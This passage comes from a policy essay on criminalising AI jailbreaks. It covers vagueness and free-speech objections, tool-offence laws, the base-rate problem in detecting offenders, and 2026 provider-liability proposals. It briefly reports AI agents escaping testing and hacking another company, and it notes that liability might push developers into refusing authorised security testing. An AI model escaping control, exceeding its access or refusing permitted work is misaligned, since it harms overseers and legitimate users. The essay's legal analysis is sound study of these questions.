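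If the law requires intent to harm, the jailbreak itself hardly matters, because someone who copies the same directions from a library book with the same plan is just as dangerous. A US law from 1999 already punishes anyone who teaches another person to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction, if the teacher intends the information to be used in a federal crime of violence or knows that the learner intends this. Congress could create a matching offence for the learner without mentioning AI.

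A compromise would be to punish people who obtain listed material "without reasonable excuse", as Britain does with information useful to terrorists. The novelist and the security worker would probably have one. But they might have to give it after the police had taken their computers, and that risk would deter some people from legitimate work.

### Vagueness and free speech in the United States

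The US Constitution requires a criminal law to be clear enough that ordinary people can know what it forbids and the police don't enforce it arbitrarily. A court can strike down a law that is too vague.

A judge applied this rule to a website's terms in the case of Lori Drew, a Missouri woman who had helped to deceive a 13-year-old girl, who later killed herself, through a fake MySpace profile. Prosecutors argued that because the profile broke MySpace's terms, Drew's access was unauthorised under the CFAA. A jury convicted her of misdemeanours in 2008, but the judge overturned the verdict the next year. He held that treating any deliberate breach of a website's terms as a crime would make the law unconstitutionally vague, partly because the website's owner would be defining the crime. A jailbreaking offence based on usage policies would face the same objection.

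Supporters could reply that a statutory list solves most of this problem and that requiring proof of intent helps with the rest. The Supreme Court has said that requiring a guilty state of mind can make a law less vague, since people who know they are doing wrong have fair warning. But models refuse many lawful requests, so a refusal gives the user only weak notice that the answer would be illegal.

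The free speech objection is harder to answer, because a prompt is made of words and the First Amendment protects receiving information as well as expressing it. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that single out speech by its subject, which a list of prohibited answers would do. It is less clear whether a chatbot's reply is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared at that stage of the case to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

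A court might well treat a ban on jailbreaking to get prohibited answers as a restriction on content, because the ban would depend on what the answer was about. A government could argue that it was regulating what a prompt does, not what it expresses. That argument worked against DeCSS, the program that unlocked DVDs, but DeCSS did the same thing whatever film was on the disc.

The First Amendment does not protect speech that forms part of a crime, such as an offer to hire a killer. A jailbreaking offence limited to people who intend harm would fit this exception fairly well. It would be hard to justify a ban on publishing jailbreak prompts the same way, because researchers, journalists and hobbyists read and share them too.

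### Laws against tools

Some countries already punish people for making or supplying tools for crime. The Budapest Convention is a cybercrime treaty with about 80 member countries, including the United States. Article 6 requires members to outlaw making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking, if the person acts intentionally and without right and means the program to be used for hacking. It covers passwords in much the same way, and members can also punish possession with the same intent.

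The word "primarily" was a compromise between covering only programs with no lawful use, which would have been almost impossible to enforce, and covering any program a criminal might use, which would have included ordinary security software. Article 6 also exempts authorised testing. Germany's version still alarmed security workers when it took effect in 2007. Two years later, the country's Constitutional Court said the law covered only programs whose makers had designed them for crime, not dual-use tools.

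A jailbreak prompt does not fit Article 6 easily. The tool has to be for one of the crimes listed in the treaty, such as illegally accessing a computer or damaging data. If getting a forbidden answer is not illegal access, a prompt that gets one is not a tool for illegal access. Malware written by the model would fit much better.

Britain has gone further with child abuse images. The Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, made it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for generating such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. It defined these tools to include electronic information as well as programs, so a prompt written for this purpose might count.

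This approach works better for child abuse images than it would for jailbreaks in general. Almost nobody has a lawful reason to make such images, so the law can define the tool by its output and allow narrow exceptions for official testing. But security workers need the same attack code as criminals. A similar offence for jailbreaks would probably have to cover only jailbreaks made to produce a few kinds of output that almost nobody may legally possess, or only sellers who know what their customers plan to do.

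### Finding the offenders: an illustration

Suppose lawmakers managed to define the offence, and providers had to find and report offenders. The following figures are illustrative, except for the number of users, which is the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in September 2026.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 users commits the offence in a given week, and a detection system catches 90% of offenders and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

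| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 120,000 | 108,000 |
| Everyone else | 1,199,880,000 | about 1,200,000 |
| Total | 1,200,000,000 | about 1,308,000 |

Only about 8% of the flagged users are offenders. The other 92% have done nothing wrong, although the system is right about 99.9% of innocent users. In general, if p is the share of users who offend, d the share of offenders detected and f the share of innocent users wrongly flagged, the share of flags that are correct is:

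dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Because p is so small, the result depends mostly on f. For half of the flags to be correct, the system could wrongly flag at most about 1 in 11,000 innocent users. For 99% to be correct, the limit would be about 1 in 1.1 million.

Even the 0.1% may be too low. Anthropic's January 2026 weapons classifiers refused 0.05% of real requests, but one person can send many. If nearly all of those refusals were mistakes and independent of each other, someone who sent 100 harmless requests in a week would have about a 5% chance of being falsely flagged at least once.

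Staff could review the flags before anyone called the police. At ten minutes each, one week's flags would take about 218,000 hours, or a week of full-time work for about 5,450 people. If reviewers kept 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, about 89% of the remaining flags would be correct, but about 12,000 innocent people would still be flagged.

Human reviewers are unlikely to be that accurate, because they would make some of the same mistakes as the software. For example, a reviewer who read the whole exchange would still not see the security worker's written permission.

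A provider could probably reduce false flags a great deal by reporting only people who repeatedly tried to get the most dangerous answers, but it would miss anyone who succeeded quickly.

### Privacy, anonymity and borders

To detect offenders, people or software must read users' conversations. People ask chatbots about illnesses, marriages and legal trouble, and in the illustration more than a million innocent users would have their conversations examined every week. Many providers already scan conversations to enforce their own rules. A user they wrongly flag may only lose an account, but could lose much more if reported to the police.

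A duty to scan might also make cases harder to prosecute in the United States. Constitutional limits on searches apply to the government, not to a company that chooses to check its own service. If the law compelled a company to search, a court could treat it as an agent of the government and exclude the evidence. Federal law on child abuse images avoids this problem by requiring providers to report what they find without requiring them to look for it.

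Investigators could ask for saved conversations once they had a suspect. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cites a 2025 case between The New York Times and Microsoft as precedent for court orders to keep chat logs, so that users can't escape prosecution by deleting them. But that case was a civil copyright dispute, and such an order only helps once somebody knows whose logs to keep.

The logs may identify an account without proving who was typing. Families share computers, criminals steal passwords, and some services need no account. Disguising a connection is also easy. The most dangerous offenders would take such precautions, while a teenager probably would not, so a ban would tend to catch the least dangerous. If someone downloaded a model and jailbroke it on their own computer, nobody else would see it.

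A ban would also be hard to enforce across borders. Countries normally extradite a suspect only if the conduct is a crime in both places, and no country is known to have a jailbreaking offence. The first to pass a ban could prosecute its own residents but would struggle to extradite anyone else. It might also need records from an American provider, and could face delays or a refusal if the conduct was legal in the United States.

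A treaty could fix this if enough countries agreed on the same offence. They would find it easier to agree on weapons instructions than on political or religious content. Without a narrow definition, a government could also prosecute someone for getting a chatbot to discuss a banned subject, because that user has bypassed a safeguard to obtain prohibited output.

### Would a ban deter anyone?

There is no direct evidence on whether a ban would deter jailbreaking, because no ban has been in force. Research on other crimes has found fairly consistently that a high chance of getting caught deters people more than a severe sentence does. Even if prosecutors in the illustration could handle 1,000 cases a week, far more than is realistic, they would charge fewer than 1% of that week's offenders.

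A closer comparison is with "booter" services, which let customers pay a small fee to knock a website offline. Many customers are young and have little technical skill. Researchers led by Ben Collier reported in 2019 that attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks after the FBI shut down 15 booter sites. In Britain, attacks stopped growing while the National Crime Agency ran search adverts warning that such services were illegal.

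This supports two of the arguments for a ban, that warnings can influence casual users and that action against sellers can disrupt a market. But the effect of the shutdowns wore off. A booter also needs servers that can flood a website with traffic, while a jailbreak may be a paragraph of text that customers can keep and share. The adverts worked partly because attacking a website was clearly illegal, and a warning about an offence that hardly anyone could define would be less convincing.

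### Duties on providers

A legislature could put the duty on providers instead. Providers are few and known to the authorities, and they can change their safeguards. Several American proposals from 2026 take this approach, though none had become law as of the latest reports.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants criminal penalties for companies whose AI systems take part in a crime. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that the law could apply to any business that owns, controls or distributes such a system. Penalties could include fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring. WUWF (2026) adds that a company could have to suspend its activities in the state. Uthmeier's office did not release the full text or say how much a company would have to know to be liable.

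Uthmeier's office cites the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025, who it says asked ChatGPT about guns, ammunition and when the campus would be busy. The Capitolist does not mention a jailbreak. If ChatGPT answered without one, a ban on bypassing safeguards would not have covered those questions, though a duty on the provider might have.

*New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes two state bills. A5607 would treat chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable for injuries to users, even if the providers had taken all reasonable care. A5090 would fine platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain harmful conduct, but platforms that had made reasonable efforts to prevent it would have a defence.

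US Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care that would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could also block the release of certain models, and that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would override state AI laws, so it could affect Florida's and New Jersey's proposals. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps.

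| Proposal | Would reasonable precautions protect the company? | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Florida criminal liability | Not specified | Proposed on 8 September 2026; no regular legislative session until March 2027 |
| New Jersey A5607 | No, for injuries to users | In the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 17 November 2026 |
| New Jersey A5090 | Yes | In committee on 17 November 2026 |
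| US Senate duty of care | Probably, since it would require reasonable steps | Talks at a standstill on 29 September 2026 |

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible, said any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On 19 November, three House members announced an outline for a separate bipartisan bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

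In March 2026, Britain's House of Lords voted for amendments that would require chatbot companies to assess and reduce risks, and would make breaches a criminal offence punishable by up to five years in prison (Figueiredo, 2026, *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers’ backing*). The government preferred to extend its existing online safety regulation to chatbots (RPC, *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*).

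All these proposals have to deal with jailbreaks. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that a developer can say it never intended the crime because the jailbroken model acted outside its safety instructions. That defence would be strong under a law that required intent, but weaker under A5607, where even reasonable care does not excuse the provider. But A5607's duty concerns injuries to users, so it might not help someone poisoned by a chatbot user.

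Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, proposes an offence that would deal with this defence better. He was responding to a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused serious harm and that the defendant had developed and deployed it. The company would then be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions to prevent the system from causing such harm or materially assisting it. Slabe models the offence on a 2023 British law under which large organisations are guilty of failing to prevent fraud unless they had reasonable procedures against it.

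Under Slabe's rule, a company's liability would depend on its conduct, not just on whether its model had been jailbroken. A company whose safeguards had withstood thousands of hours of testing, and which fixed the jailbreak quickly, would have a good defence, but one that had ignored a detailed report of the same jailbreak would not. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability, meaning guilt without fault, because it would convict careful companies along with negligent ones. This objection is especially strong for jailbreaks, since no provider has found a way to prevent them all. He is more sympathetic to strict liability in civil cases, where the main aim is to compensate victims.

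Provider liability could still make the security worker's job harder. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* examines ten state measures, four of them already law. Michigan's HB 4668 directs large developers to treat "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk, with no exception for attacks the target's owner has authorised. A developer worried about penalties could respond by blocking authorised tests as well. Lawmakers could make this less likely by excluding authorised work from the definition and by considering unnecessary refusals when they judge whether a provider's precautions are reasonable.
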